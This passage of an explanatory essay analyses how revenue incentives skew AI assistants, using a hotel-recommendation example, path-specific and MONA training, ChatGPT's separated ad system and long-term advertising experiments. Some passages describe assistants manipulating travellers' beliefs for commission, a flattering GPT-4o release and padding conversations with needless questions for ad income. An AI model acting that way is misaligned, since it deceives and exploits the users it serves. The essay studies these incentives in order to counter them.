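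The results suggest that such training reduces influence but doesn't eliminate it. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the answers more helpful but increased the differences between groups. Every method Demir and colleagues tried slowed this increase, but none prevented it. One method, which made the model's next-word probabilities similar for both prompts, did well on tests with fixed choices but worse on free text, where the model inserted short remarks about the person's race or gender. A hotel assistant trained this way might name A whatever the commissions were, but still describe C more warmly when C paid more. The experiments covered only race and gender, so it isn't known how well the methods work for commissions.

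Training a model to ignore things can also go too far. In *Resist and Update*, Yang and Yeung (2026) studied models that change their answers under pressure, such as when a user sounds confident. Models trained only to resist pressure also resisted new forms of it, but they almost stopped responding to evidence. A hotel deployer would therefore need some training pairs in which only the commission changes and the answer should stay the same, and others in which the price or quality changes and the answer should change accordingly.

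### How old rankings bias new models

Suppose the deployer removes commissions from the inputs and from the training reward, and trains a new model to predict which hotels travellers click on. The training clicks come from last year, when the site ranked hotels by u + r, which put C first, A second and B third. Assume that all travellers look at the first hotel, half look at the second and one in three look at the third.

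| Position | Hotel | Clicks among those who look | Clicks per 1,000 travellers | Clicks ÷ share who look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 24% | 240 | 240 |
| 2 | A | 40% | 200 | 400 |
| 3 | B | 30% | 100 | 300 |

C has the most clicks, although travellers who look at A are much more likely to click on it. A model trained on the raw click counts would rank C first again, which would bring C more clicks. The old commission would therefore keep affecting the results even after the deployer had deleted every record of it.

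The last column shows each hotel's clicks after the usual correction, which divides them by the probability that a traveller looked at the hotel. A click in a position that few people look at therefore counts for more. The corrected order is A, B, C.

Yadav and colleagues tested this correction with simulated clicks on two data sets, one of them from Microsoft's search engine. Methods that used uncorrected clicks improved little with more data, while the corrected method approached the accuracy of models trained on the true relevance of every item. Hiding which group an item belonged to did not give the groups exposure in line with their merit. On the Microsoft data, a method that first estimated relevance and then adjusted the ranking also failed to remove the disparity. Its relevance estimates were about 14% too low for one group and almost exactly right for the other, so the adjustment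 relied on inaccurate estimates of merit.

The correction works only if every hotel had some chance of being seen. If last year's assistant only ever named hotel C, its logs contain no data on A, and no formula can estimate how often travellers would have clicked on it. The deployer would have to show A to some travellers to find out. Even after the correction, clicks are a proxy for user value.

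Past favouritism can mislead researchers as well. Jürgensmeier and Skiera treat a product's sales rank as a legitimate reason for showing it prominently. If Amazon had increased a product's sales by favouring it earlier, adjusting for sales rank would hide part of the favouritism.

### Cutting the path through the traveller's beliefs

The methods so far limit the effect of money on the recommendation. A recommendation also affects how much money the deployer earns, and it can do so in two ways:

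recommendation → purchase → revenue

recommendation → belief → purchase → revenue

On the first path, the assistant shows the traveller a hotel, and the traveller books it. On the second, the assistant changes what the traveller believes, for example that a holiday without a spa is a waste of money, and the traveller books C as a result. An assistant trained on revenue has an incentive to use both paths.

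*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* proposes rewarding a system only for effects that avoid the second path. The method suits what the paper calls delicate states, which are easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for. A person's beliefs are an example, because few people would trust a company to decide what its customers should believe.

The ordinary objective for a message a is the revenue that follows from a and from the belief that a produces. The path-specific objective replaces that belief with the one that a default message, written ā, would have produced:

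ordinary: revenue(a, belief after a)

path-specific: revenue(a, belief after ā)

Suppose the default message is a plain recommendation of A, and plain recommendations don't change what travellers believe about spas.

| Message | Chance of booking | Expected commission | Chance of booking with the default belief | Commission credited in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, plainly described | 90% | 0.9 | 90% | 0.9 |
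| C, plainly described | 25% | 2 | 25% | 2 |
| C, with the claim about spas | 75% | 6 | 25% | 2 |

The claim about spas triples the deployer's income, but training does not reward the model for the increase, so it gives the model no incentive to make the claim.

C still earns more credit than A, because cutting the path through belief removes only the reward for persuasion. The model is still rewarded for recommending whatever pays the deployer most. To make the model's decisions fully independent of revenue, the deployer must also cut the first path, for example by scoring plain recommendations on user value alone.

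Training has to estimate beliefs that the traveller never held. The paper suggests three ways to do this. The most principled is to simulate how the traveller's beliefs would develop under a default assistant that the developer trusts. A simpler one is to assume a rule for how beliefs usually change. The simplest is to use the traveller's beliefs at the start of the conversation, which is reasonable if they would change little anyway. Whichever the developer chooses, the estimate must not depend on the message the model is being trained to write, or the incentive returns.

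The developer needs a good deal of causal knowledge to draw the right diagram, and any path the diagram leaves out can still carry an incentive. For example, the assistant might change the traveller's beliefs indirectly by sending them to a magazine article about spas. The developer also has to observe beliefs at least partly and decide which of them the assistant may legitimately change, since even telling someone that a hotel is next to a motorway changes a belief.

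Experiments alone can't supply this knowledge. An A/B test can show how many people book after reading the claim about spas, but not how many would book if they read it and kept the belief they would have had without it, because nobody does that. According to the paper, path-specific effects that extend over more than one step can't be identified from experiments without further assumptions. Developers can calculate them in a simulation, but the accuracy of the result depends on how closely the simulated traveller matches real ones.

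A related method shortens the period over which training gives credit. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, reward each action for its immediate result and for an overseer's forecast of its usefulness, but not for what happens later. A hotel assistant trained this way would have no incentive to spend months encouraging a taste for spas, unless the overseer approved of it. It could still push C in today's answer, because the method doesn't address bad behaviour that is rewarded within a single step. The researchers also warn that the method may reduce performance somewhat, since the model won't discover good strategies whose value the overseer doesn't recognise.

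### Harm without an incentive

A system can change people's beliefs even if its training doesn't reward it for this. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* shows this in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who received good recommendations came back more often, and all users became more interested in the kinds of article they saw. The developers regularly replaced the worst recommenders with copies of the best, which favoured systems that made people's tastes more predictable.

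Path-specific training took less than 15% longer, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and it slowed the drift in simulated users' preferences but did not stop it. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, because the users came to like whatever they saw. An accurate recommender caused more drift because it showed them the same topics more often.

The method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. The paper suggests that political preferences may be fairly stable, since they already withstand pressure from many sides, but says stability is hard to prove. For the hotel assistant, the deployer would have to find out whether travellers who often see spa hotels come to want spas. If they do, an assistant with no incentive to change their tastes could still change them.

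A model trained this way can also take advantage of beliefs it didn't create. In another of the paper's simulations, an agent tries to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts, but a person blocks the short route. The trained agent won't push the person into the river, but if the person falls in by accident, it takes the short route. Likewise, a hotel assistant with a revenue term would have no incentive to persuade a traveller that spas are essential, but if an advertisement had already done so, the assistant could still earn its commission by recommending C.

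### Does this give up harmless income?

One objection is that a deployer can sometimes earn more without making the traveller worse off. When A and D are equally good for the traveller, a deployer that chooses between them at random earns an average of 2 per booking, while one that always chooses D earns 3. Under a no-influence guarantee, the deployer gives up the extra 1 per booking, and no traveller benefits directly.

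That loss is limited to ties and near-ties. The deployer still collects the commission on whatever it recommends, and it can sell advertisements through a separate system. The income from ties may also come at travellers' expense. Once A's owners learn that D wins every tie, they have a reason to offer a commission of 4, and D's owners then have a reason to offer 5. Travellers lose nothing if the hotels absorb these commissions, but if the hotels add them to their prices, travellers pay for the bidding between two equally good hotels.

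The bigger problem is that A's commission of 1 in the earlier example can't cover a running cost of 3 per traveller. The deployer could solve this by charging every hotel the same amount. In the model of *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation* (2026), only the difference between two sellers' commissions matters when the platform chooses its algorithm, and that difference is zero when the commissions are equal.

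Suppose every hotel pays a flat 4 per booking. At any weight λ, each offer gains the same 4λ, so the traveller gets A. The deployer earns as much as it would have by recommending B under the old commissions, and the traveller gets 10 instead of 7. The fee must be a fixed amount, because a fixed percentage would again favour expensive rooms.

This calculation assumes that hotels keep their prices the same. Suppose instead that user value and commissions are both in dollars, and that each hotel passes on the whole change in its fee. A's price rises by 3 and C's falls by 4, so A, B and C are now worth 7, 7 and 8 to the traveller. The assistant recommends C, now the best offer. The traveller gets 8, less than the 10 that A used to provide but more than the 7 from B. So even in this less favourable case, a deployer that needs 4 per booking leaves the traveller better off by charging a flat fee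 than by letting commissions influence the assistant's recommendations.

A flat fee leaves one conflict of interest. The deployer earns 4 if the traveller books any hotel and nothing if the traveller stays at home, so it still gains by persuading people to take trips they would be better off without.

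## The case for keeping revenue out of the model

The strictest position is that every revenue interest should be kept away from the model that writes the answers, including the interest in bookings that remains under a flat fee. A deployer can either sell advertisements through a separate system that has no effect on the answer, as OpenAI has done with ChatGPT since February 2026, or carry no advertisements and charge for the service, as Anthropic does with Claude.

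### ChatGPT's separate advertising system

OpenAI first tested advertisements on logged-in adults in the United States who used the Free tier or Go, a low-cost paid tier. *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) gives its main principle as "answer independence", which means that advertisements don't influence the answers and that OpenAI optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user. OpenAI labels each advertisement and keeps it separate from the answer. At launch, it kept advertisements away from the topics of health, mental health and politics, and from users it believed to be under 18. Advertisers receive totals, such as the number of clicks, but not users' conversations.

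The business grew quickly. By the end of August it was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year from tens of thousands of advertisers, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

On October 21, OpenAI published an engineering account of the system, *How we built ChatGPT's novel ad stack for user trust and relevance* (2026). A news report the next day, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), describes these steps:

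1. The advertising system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its content.
2. It searches an index for advertisements that roughly match.
3. A language model trained for this job interprets the chat and nominates candidates.
4. Other checks cover eligibility, relevance, likely engagement, the advertiser's budget and OpenAI's policies, and remove duplicates.
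5. An auction, not the language model, decides the placement and the price.
6. A last check can drop an advertisement that is inappropriate or arrives too late.
7. ChatGPT shows the advertisement below its reply, with a neutral introduction that a different model writes.

Southern (2026) explains in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* that advertisers can't see the search queries from the first step, and that OpenAI has no plans to report results for individual prompts. The services, models and code that choose advertisements are separate from those that write replies, so ChatGPT can answer even when the advertising service is down.

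### What the separation protects

Under this design, the advertising system receives information from the conversation, but the model that answers never receives the bids. A hotel assistant built this way would therefore recommend A whatever the owners of B and C bid. The design applies the idea of hiding the commission to a whole system instead of one column in a table. If the training reward also excludes revenue, the answer meets the no-influence guarantee.

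Revenue is still traded off against relevance, but in choosing the advertisement below the answer rather than in producing the answer itself. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* describes a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" that aims to maximise value for both advertisers and users. In the standard form of such an auction, the system multiplies each bid by the advertisement's relevance, and the winner pays just enough to stay ahead of the runner-up. Suppose advertiser B bids $3 per click with a relevance of 0.9 and advertiser C bids $5 with a relevance of 0.5. B wins by 2.7 to 2.5 and pays about $2.78. If C raises its bid to $6, it scores 3.0 and wins, so a high enough bid can still outweigh a poor match.

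This matters because people act on advertisements. Suppose the assistant recommends A to everyone, C's advertisement appears underneath, and one traveller in ten books C instead. Average user value falls from 10 to 9.4, the same loss as if the assistant had recommended C one time in ten. The page as a whole therefore violates the no-harm guarantee, even though the answer meets the no-influence guarantee.

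The traveller is still better protected than with a paid recommendation, because they saw A first and know that someone paid for C. The advertisement might even show a better room that the assistant missed. OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) calls a click a potentially meaningful signal that an advertisement was relevant and helped someone move forward. But a traveller who leaves A for C also clicks, whether or not C is the better room.

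### Anthropic's case against any advertising

Anthropic published its position in *Claude is a space to think* on February 4, 2026 (Vice, *Anthropic says Claude stays ad free*), five days before OpenAI's test began. The company said users would see no sponsored links beside their conversations with Claude, advertisers would not influence its responses, and the responses would contain no product placements users didn't ask for. Anthropic earns its money from enterprise contracts and paid subscriptions.

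If a user mentions trouble sleeping, for example, an assistant with no advertising would explore causes such as stress, habits or conditions in the bedroom. An assistant that depends on advertising would also consider whether the conversation is a chance to sell something. Helping the user and making a sale often lead to the same answer, but the user can't tell when they don't.

That example concerns advertising that affects the answer, which OpenAI also rules out. Anthropic has other objections that apply even to separate advertisements:

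- People tell an assistant more than they would type into a search engine, and an appreciable share of conversations with Claude are sensitive or deeply personal.
- Advertising rewards a company for the time people spend and how often they return, while the most useful conversation may be a short one.
- In other products, advertising incentives have tended to expand once they became part of revenue targets.
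- Developers are still learning how the goals they set for a model turn into behaviour, so an advertising incentive could have unpredictable effects.

OpenAI's exclusion of sensitive topics partly answers the first objection. The last objection applies only if the incentive affects the model's training or the choice of which model to release. The second and third are stronger because they concern the company's decisions rather than the flow of data between two systems. They also resemble Lange's argument about conflicts of interest.

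Anthropic sells a rival product and benefits from the contrast, though it acknowledges that its choice has costs and that other companies might reasonably choose differently. It also says it may change its mind, and promises to be open about why if it does. OpenAI's promise sounds firmer, since it says that independent answers are among the things that "will always remain true". But companies change course on advertising. In 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called combining advertising with AI "uniquely unsettling", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026). The company announced its advertising test in January 2026, after internal documents had projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of the year.

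Both companies make specific promises about advertisers' money and more general ones about their own. OpenAI describes ChatGPT's answers as "independent and unbiased". Anthropic wants Claude's only incentive to be giving a helpful answer, and cites the constitution that guides Claude's training, which has genuine helpfulness as a core principle. Read broadly, either promise would cover a user who asks whether the free version is good enough. A specific rule would require the assistant to give the same advice whether or not its maker profits from an upgrade.

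Bookings raise a similar question. Anthropic expects Claude to complete purchases and reservations, on the principle that the user starts the transaction, not an advertiser. That principle would keep C's owners from inserting their hotel into a conversation about insomnia, but it would not settle how the assistant should choose when a traveller asks for a room and the hotels pay different commissions. If the maker of an ad-free assistant took those commissions, it would have the same conflict of interest as the hotel assistant's deployer.

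### Where the company's interest can still get in

Separating the systems does not separate the answer from advertising income completely, because the conversation determines which advertisements appear:

answer → conversation → advertisement → revenue

Suppose two versions of the hotel assistant both recommend hotel A, but the second adds a paragraph about spa holidays. If spa hotels bid more than ordinary ones, the second version attracts more valuable advertisements. A deployer that releases whichever version earns more would choose the second, even though no bid influenced either answer.

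The first part of this path is documented, since OpenAI matches advertisements to the conversation. Choosing a model by its advertising income is only a possibility. There is better evidence that OpenAI has based release decisions on usage, as when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025. ChatGPT had no advertising then, so removing advertisements would not have removed the pressure to increase usage. The newsletter Tech Rundown reports that OpenAI bought Statsig, a maker of A/B testing tools, for more than $1 billion in September 2025. Such tools can compare versions on user value as easily as on income, so the purchase doesn't show which measure OpenAI uses to decide a release.

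Training for engagement is also documented outside advertising, most clearly at Chai and Meta. Advertising would give a company another reason to do it. Suppose each reply carries one advertisement, which earns 5 cents on average. An assistant that recommends A in its first reply earns 5 cents, while one that asks three unnecessary questions first, each in a separate reply, earns 20. The traveller ends up at A both times, so a test of the recommendation alone would miss the difference. There is no evidence here that OpenAI trains ChatGPT to prolong conversations for this reason, and doing so would break its promise to optimise answers for helpfulness.

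The pressure for more integrated formats has the most evidence behind it. In the August announcement, OpenAI said it would explore ways for businesses to interact with people "in more native ways". The advertisements have already moved beyond a single card below a reply:

- OpenAI has tested placements with several advertisers at once, which increases the number of advertisements it can sell, as MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT* reports.
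- In September it began testing Sponsored Agents, which *Reimagining advertising with AI* (2026) introduces. Someone who clicks an advertisement can start a conversation with an agent that the business sponsors.
- In October it announced visual advertisements that appear while ChatGPT generates an image, in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). They carry labels and stay separate from the image, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

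None of these formats puts a paid recommendation into ChatGPT's own answer. Sponsored Agents come closest to blurring the difference between paid and independent answers, because the traveller moves from one conversation to another. A traveller who asks ChatGPT whether C is noisy should get an independent answer, but after clicking C's advertisement, they may put the same question to an agent that C's owners pay for.

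OpenAI's financial goals make further changes more likely. Battelle (2026), in *Again, What About the AI Ads?*, refers to OpenAI's promise of $100 billion in advertising revenue by 2030. At the end of August, it was earning at a yearly rate of about $1 per weekly user. With the 1.2 billion weekly users it reported in October, $100 billion would be about $83 each. Even if the number of users doubled, OpenAI would need more than forty times as much from each one. Part of the increase could come from better matching, higher prices and expansion into countries where it had barely begun to sell, but an obvious way to get the rest would be to show more advertisements, or more persuasive ones. Battelle also notes that OpenAI may change direction, since it has been moving ChatGPT towards a paid product for office work, with less room for advertising.

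OpenAI also keeps the people who build its advertising less separate than the code. Its job advertisement *Software Engineer, Ad Formats* describes the monetisation team as working across engineering, product, research and design. This differs from the separation of teams that Lange recommends, though it is ordinary in a technology company and doesn't mean the team has any say in how OpenAI trains ChatGPT's answers.

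Subscriptions create a revenue interest too. A traveller who pays 20 a month brings in 20 whether the assistant recommends A, B or C, so the reason to favour C disappears. Long conversations don't bring in more money either, and they use more computing power. In both respects a flat subscription is safer for the user than commissions or advertising. But the company still gains when a user upgrades or keeps paying, so it could train an assistant to mention the paid plan too readily or to make people feel dependent on the assistant.

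Charging by usage restores the link between income and the length of an answer. OpenAI lists usage-based access for developers among its sources of revenue. When customers pay for each unit of text, an assistant that writes twice as much to solve the same problem brings in twice as much revenue. A business customer may notice the higher bill and switch to a competitor, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it.

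### Who pays for free access?

The main reply to Anthropic's position is that advertising lets people use a good assistant without paying for it. OpenAI makes this argument for its Free and Go tiers. Free users can also turn off ads in exchange for fewer messages a day.

Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, turn the argument into an economic model. One company offers a menu of plans, each with a quality q, an amount of advertising a between 0 and 1, and a price. Users differ in how much they value quality, from v = 0 to v = 1. The company knows how these values are spread but not which user has which value, so each user picks the plan that suits them best. In simplified notation,

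user's benefit = v × q × (1 − d × a) − price

where d is the share of the assistant's quality that full advertising destroys. The company's profit from the user is

profit = price + m × q × a + b × (a − a²/2) − q²/2

The last term is the cost of computing. The two middle terms are advertising revenue, and m measures how much more the company earns from advertising when the assistant is better.

Advertising can make an assistant less useful even when it doesn't influence the answers, because people may trust the assistant less or tell it less. Ji and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants in which 27% said advertising would make them less willing to use personalisation. A traveller who no longer mentions a bad back, for example, gets worse hotel advice from the same model.

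With no advertising, the company in this model supplies a quality of 2v − 1 to users whose value for quality, v, is more than 1/2, and nothing useful to everyone else. It could afford to offer the others a cheap, modest plan, but some of its better-paying customers would then switch to that plan unless it cut its other prices.

Advertising changes this calculation because each user brings in money that depends on the quality of the service. With the illustrative values d = 0.8, m = 0.5 and b = 0.1, and no limit on advertising, everyone gets at least some useful service. A user with v = 0.5, who got nothing before, now has a benefit of 0.04. About three-quarters of users are better off.

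The other quarter of users are worse off, including people who never see an advertisement. A user with v = 0.95 gets the same ad-free service as before, but its price rises from 0.65 to 0.70. The company can charge more for this service because it has put advertisements into the middle plans and lowered their quality, which makes those plans a less attractive alternative. Anyone who defends advertising by saying that subscribers can pay to avoid it has to account for this increase.

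### Limiting advertising without banning it

Ji and colleagues also find that users as a whole can do best under a moderate limit on advertising. With the same illustrative numbers, the formulas give these results:

| Most advertising allowed (a) | Users who get useful service | Total benefit to users (no advertising = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 109 |
| 0.85 | 100% | 136 |
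| 1 | 100% | 121 |

A ban leaves half the users without useful service. Without a limit, everyone has service, but the advertisements spoil more of it than necessary. A limit of 0.85 preserves most of the advertising revenue and improves the cheaper plans, which also forces the company to offer its premium users a better deal.

The best limit on advertising depends on how much advertising lowers quality and how much a better assistant raises advertising revenue. If full advertising halves quality (d = 0.5) but a better assistant adds little to advertising revenue (m = 0.2), a ban gives users the highest total benefit, because the company has too little reason to spend its advertising income on a better service. Ji and colleagues assume that better service makes advertising more valuable. They base this on how companies describe their products, and acknowledge that those descriptions don't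 establish cause and effect.

In the model, when computing gets cheaper, the company improves the service, reduces advertising on the middle plans and gives more people an ad-free plan. But advertising revenue can still grow, because the users who still see advertisements are using a better assistant, and each of them is worth more to advertisers. A fall in the amount of advertising therefore doesn't mean that the company depends on it less.

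These results support a limit on advertising more than they support any particular level. The model has only one company, so no user can leave for an ad-free rival. Without advertising, that company would give half of its users nothing, which understates what a real company may offer. Anthropic has a free tier and says it keeps investing in smaller models to improve it. A company may want free users because some will later pay, or because its mission includes wide access. Investors or paying customers have to cover the cost in the meantime, and OpenAI's projected losses suggest how large that cost can be.

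The share of quality that full advertising destroys, d, is fixed in the model, but a real deployer can change it. Keeping advertisements out of the answer is one way to reduce d, so that users lose less quality for the same revenue. More persuasive formats could raise d again without adding advertisements, and a limit on their number alone would not prevent that.

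## Does treating users well pay better in the long run?

A company might limit its advertising without any rule if too many advertisements drove its users away. Similarly, a traveller who regrets staying at hotel C may book elsewhere next time, and the deployer then loses every later commission from that traveller. If such losses were usually large enough, the deployer could train its assistant to maximise revenue over several years, and the assistant would learn to recommend A with little other correction to the revenue term. It would then be much easier to argue for weighing revenue and user value together.

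Short A/B tests can't show whether treating users well pays better in the long run, because people take time to notice a change and longer to act on it. A few companies have run tests that lasted months or years.

### Learning to ignore poor advertisements

People who click on a useless advertisement may be less willing to click on the next one. Google's engineers call this "ads blindness", and they call a growing willingness to click "ads sightedness". Both are hard to measure in an ordinary A/B test. A group that sees more advertisements clicks differently from the first day because its pages are different, and this immediate effect can hide the slower change in willingness to click.

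*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two ways to measure how much users learn from the pages they see. One is to show both groups identical pages after the test ends, so any remaining difference must come from what each group saw earlier. The other is to show the changed pages to a new set of users each day, for that day only, and compare them with users who have been seeing those pages all along. Both sets see the same pages that day, so the difference between them measures how much the long-exposed users have learned so far.

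Google used these methods to test changes to the number and ranking of its search advertisements, usually for about three months at a time. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that in ten such tests, people's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, and whether it rose or fell depended on the quality of the advertisements they had already seen or clicked. The paper measures quality by how relevant the advertisement was and how good a page it led to.

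In response to the results, Google changed its auction in 2011 to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click. It also cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues say this cut was good for both users and the business. This is the best evidence that treating users well can pay, but it comes from Google's own advertising team, which gave no revenue figures for the mobile cut.

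Other companies have had similar experiences with quality. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, collected examples for a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities:

- Facebook ranked posts for a random group of users with fewer penalties for low quality, including those for clickbait and for pages that exist to carry advertisements. After a month, these users were more active by most measures. After two years, they were less active.
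- YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of the comparison group.
- Bing deliberately made its search results worse for some users. They put more effort into rewording their searches at first, but gradually came back less often.

A system that maximised activity would have chosen the wrong policy for Facebook over a one-month horizon but the right one over two years. Most of the workshop's participants thought such reversals between short-term and long-term results were rare outside content quality, pricing and games that charge players too aggressively. At Netflix, a review of 200 A/B tests found that the launch decision made after two weeks would have matched the one made after two months in 95% of cases.

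That counts against the idea that a longer horizon protects users. If the long-run effect on a company's metrics usually has the same sign as the short-run effect, a longer horizon will seldom stop a change that makes money at users' expense. But two months may be too short to tell, and few platforms have run enough year-long tests to know how often the effect reverses later.

### How many people leave when advertising increases?

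Pandora, an internet radio service, ran the most informative test of the quantity of advertising. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports on almost 35 million listeners between June 2014 and April 2016. Pandora randomly assigned nine groups to different schedules, with three, four or six breaks an hour and between one and two advertisements in each break. Advertisers didn't fill every slot, so the groups heard between 2.7 and 5.0 advertisements an hour.

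The effect of extra advertisements on listening took 12 to 15 months to level off. By the last month, one more advertisement an hour, an increase of about 28%, had reduced listening by 2.1%. A test of a month or two would have found only about a third of that reduction. Most of the lost listening came from people who listened on fewer days or stopped entirely, rather than from shorter sessions. The extra advertisement also raised the share of people who no longer listened by 0.34 percentage points, and the share who paid for an ad-free subscription by 0.14 points.

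The researchers' agreement with Pandora kept them from publishing a full analysis of costs and benefits. But their figures allow a rough calculation of how many advertisements people heard:

1.28 × 0.98 ≈ 1.25

Pandora listeners who got 28% more advertisements per hour listened 2% less, so they heard about 25% more advertisements in total. A short test would have suggested about 27%, so waiting almost two years barely changed the estimate that matters to the company, even though it tripled the measured loss of listening. Advertising income would fall only if the extra supply lowered the average price of an advertisement by about a fifth or more. That could happen, since Pandora already had slots it couldn't fill, but the drop in listening alone would not make the extra advertisements unprofitable.

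The app-store experiment by Rashid and Yoganarasimhan supports the same conclusion. Showing six advertisements instead of one reduced daily engagement by up to 2.2%, in addition to reducing installs, and engagement kept declining among users who saw at least four. However, revenue per user rose by 43%, so the company would have to lose another 30% of that higher revenue to return to its starting point. The 66 days of data show no sign of a loss that large, although Pandora's results suggest the decline could continue for a year. The store also has more than 70% of its market, so many dissatisfied users have few alternatives.

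Rashid and Yoganarasimhan also describe a 2025 study by Moshary that compared an online shopping site's pages with and without advertisements. Treating users better by removing the advertisements led them to buy more and earned the site more commission, but the extra commission didn't make up for the lost advertising income.

Some advertising doesn't harm users. Stanford GSB's *What People Really Think About Search Engine Ads* describes a 2017 test on nearly three million search engine users, half of whom saw the usual number of prominent advertisements for two months. According to Goli and colleagues, people used the search engine more when its advertising was more prominent, which suggests that the advertisements gave them useful information. When advertisements are useful, the revenue interest and the users' interest favour the same choice, as in the hotel example with the commissions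 reversed.

### What is Facebook worth without advertisements?

All of these tests infer users' welfare from their behaviour. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, instead asked how much money people would accept to give up Facebook for a month. They used a test Facebook had been running since 2013, in which a random 0.5% of users never see ads in their news feed.

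In March and April 2022, the researchers surveyed 53,083 users in 13 countries. Each received one random offer between $5 and $100 to deactivate their Facebook account for a month. To give people a reason to answer honestly, the researchers told them that a random selection of those who accepted would get a real offer. 113 people stayed off Facebook for the month and received the money.

The median user without advertisements valued a month of Facebook at $31.95, and the median user with them valued it at $31.04. The difference of about 90 cents could easily be due to chance. But people who saw advertisements spent 9.4% less time on Facebook, so a researcher who measured only time would have found a clear effect.

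A statistically insignificant difference doesn't show that advertisements are harmless. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the median valuation runs from a loss of $3.06 a month to a gain of $1.25. The data therefore support a bounded-harm guarantee that advertisements lower the median valuation by no more than about $3 a month, or a tenth of what Facebook is worth to the median user. Facebook earned a similar amount, $3.18 a month, from its average user worldwide at the time, but about $16 in the United States and Canada. The medians are also weak evidence about people at the extremes, such as someone who sees gambling advertisements every day.

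People who had left Facebook because of its advertisements couldn't answer the survey. The researchers found little sign of this problem, since users who saw advertisements had, if anything, been on Facebook slightly longer than those who didn't. Five of the seven researchers worked at Meta, Facebook's owner, during the study.

The comparison also leaves out possible harm from what people buy and from the design of Facebook itself. A user who overpaid for a pair of shoes after seeing an advertisement might value Facebook as highly as before. Slides by Collis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues list purchases that follow a click among the things a full analysis would have to include. Both groups also used a product built by a company that depends on advertising, so if that dependence made the feed worse for everyone, the two groups would still value it equally. The experiment measured the effect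 of seeing advertisements, which is much narrower than the effect of the company's revenue interest.

### Two weeks of "long-term value"

Some companies have built a longer horizon into the system that chooses advertisements. In 2023, Meta's researchers tested this with reinforcement learning, as Xu, Bhandari and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, describe. Meta's existing auction multiplied each bid by the probability of a conversion, meaning that the user did what the advertiser wanted, such as buying something or subscribing. The new version used

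score = 0.04 × (bid × conversion probability) + 0.96 × Q

where Q is a prediction of all the conversions that would follow if the user saw this advertisement now and the old auction chose the later ones. Although Q has the larger weight, it is a much smaller number than the bid, and the researchers kept its contribution below 8% of the score.

A neural network learned Q from users' histories. For each advertisement, the training target was

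conversion now (0 or 1) + 0.8^τ × Q at the user's next interaction, τ days later

Suppose a user ignores an advertisement today and returns in three days, when the network predicts 0.5 further conversions. The target for today is 0 + 0.51 × 0.5, or about 0.26. With a discount factor of 0.8 a day, a conversion a week later counts for 21% of one today, and one two weeks later for about 4%. The researchers also kept only about 15 days of each user's history, though they were working on extending this to 60.

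The test ran for six weeks with 40 million users in each group. Conversions rose by 4% to 10%, while the number of advertisements stayed about the same. The researchers also proved that, if the predictions are exact, the new rule never leads to fewer expected conversions than the old one. This result has the same form as a no-harm guarantee, but it covers conversions instead of user value.

"Long-term value" therefore meant the number of times users did what advertisers wanted over roughly the next two weeks. It didn't measure whether people were happy with what they bought or still used the service a year later. Someone who bought three things and regretted all of them would have counted as three successes. Extending the window to 60 days would have added more purchases to the count but still not measured regret.

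### When losing users is profitable

Training a model to maximize revenue over a longer period protects users only if the deployer loses more revenue when badly treated users leave than it gains from treating them badly while they stay. A short calculation shows how many users might have to leave for that to happen.

Suppose the hotel assistant makes the same recommendation to a traveller every time, and after each stay the traveller leaves for good with probability d. The company discounts later income by a factor γ per booking, so at γ = 0.95 a commission from the next booking is worth 95% of one today. The total expected commission from one traveller is

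r + γ(1 − d)r + γ²(1 − d)²r + … = r / (1 − γ(1 − d))

Suppose 2% of travellers leave after a stay at A and 5% after a stay at C. A pays 1 and C pays 8, as before.

| Discount factor per booking (γ) | Total from always recommending A | Total from always recommending C | Share who must leave after each stay at C for A to earn as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 50 | 160 | 16% |
| 0.99 | 34 | 134 | 23% |
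| 0.95 | 14 | 82 | 53% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 33 | Not possible |

Travellers leave two and a half times as fast with C as with A, yet C earns the deployer more in every row. Without discounting, the formula reduces to r/d. Since C pays eight times as much as A, A would earn the deployer more only if C drove travellers away more than eight times as fast. A traveller who always gets C books 20 times on average before leaving and loses 6 each time, or 120 in total.

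Discounting makes this worse. For someone who books twice a year, a factor of 0.95 per booking is a discount of about 10% a year, an ordinary rate for a business. At that rate, more than half of the travellers would have to leave after every stay at C for A to be more profitable. At a factor of 0.8, C is more profitable even if every traveller leaves after a single stay, because a commission of 8 today is worth more than the discounted total of all the commissions from A.

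The horizon does matter when the harmful option pays only a little more. If C paid 2 instead of 8, a deployer that didn't discount future income would earn 50 from A and 40 from C, so it would recommend A. At γ = 0.95, it would earn about 14 from A and about 21 from C, so it would recommend C. Google's search advertisements may resemble this case, since a poor advertisement adds little income and makes people less likely to click on good ones later.

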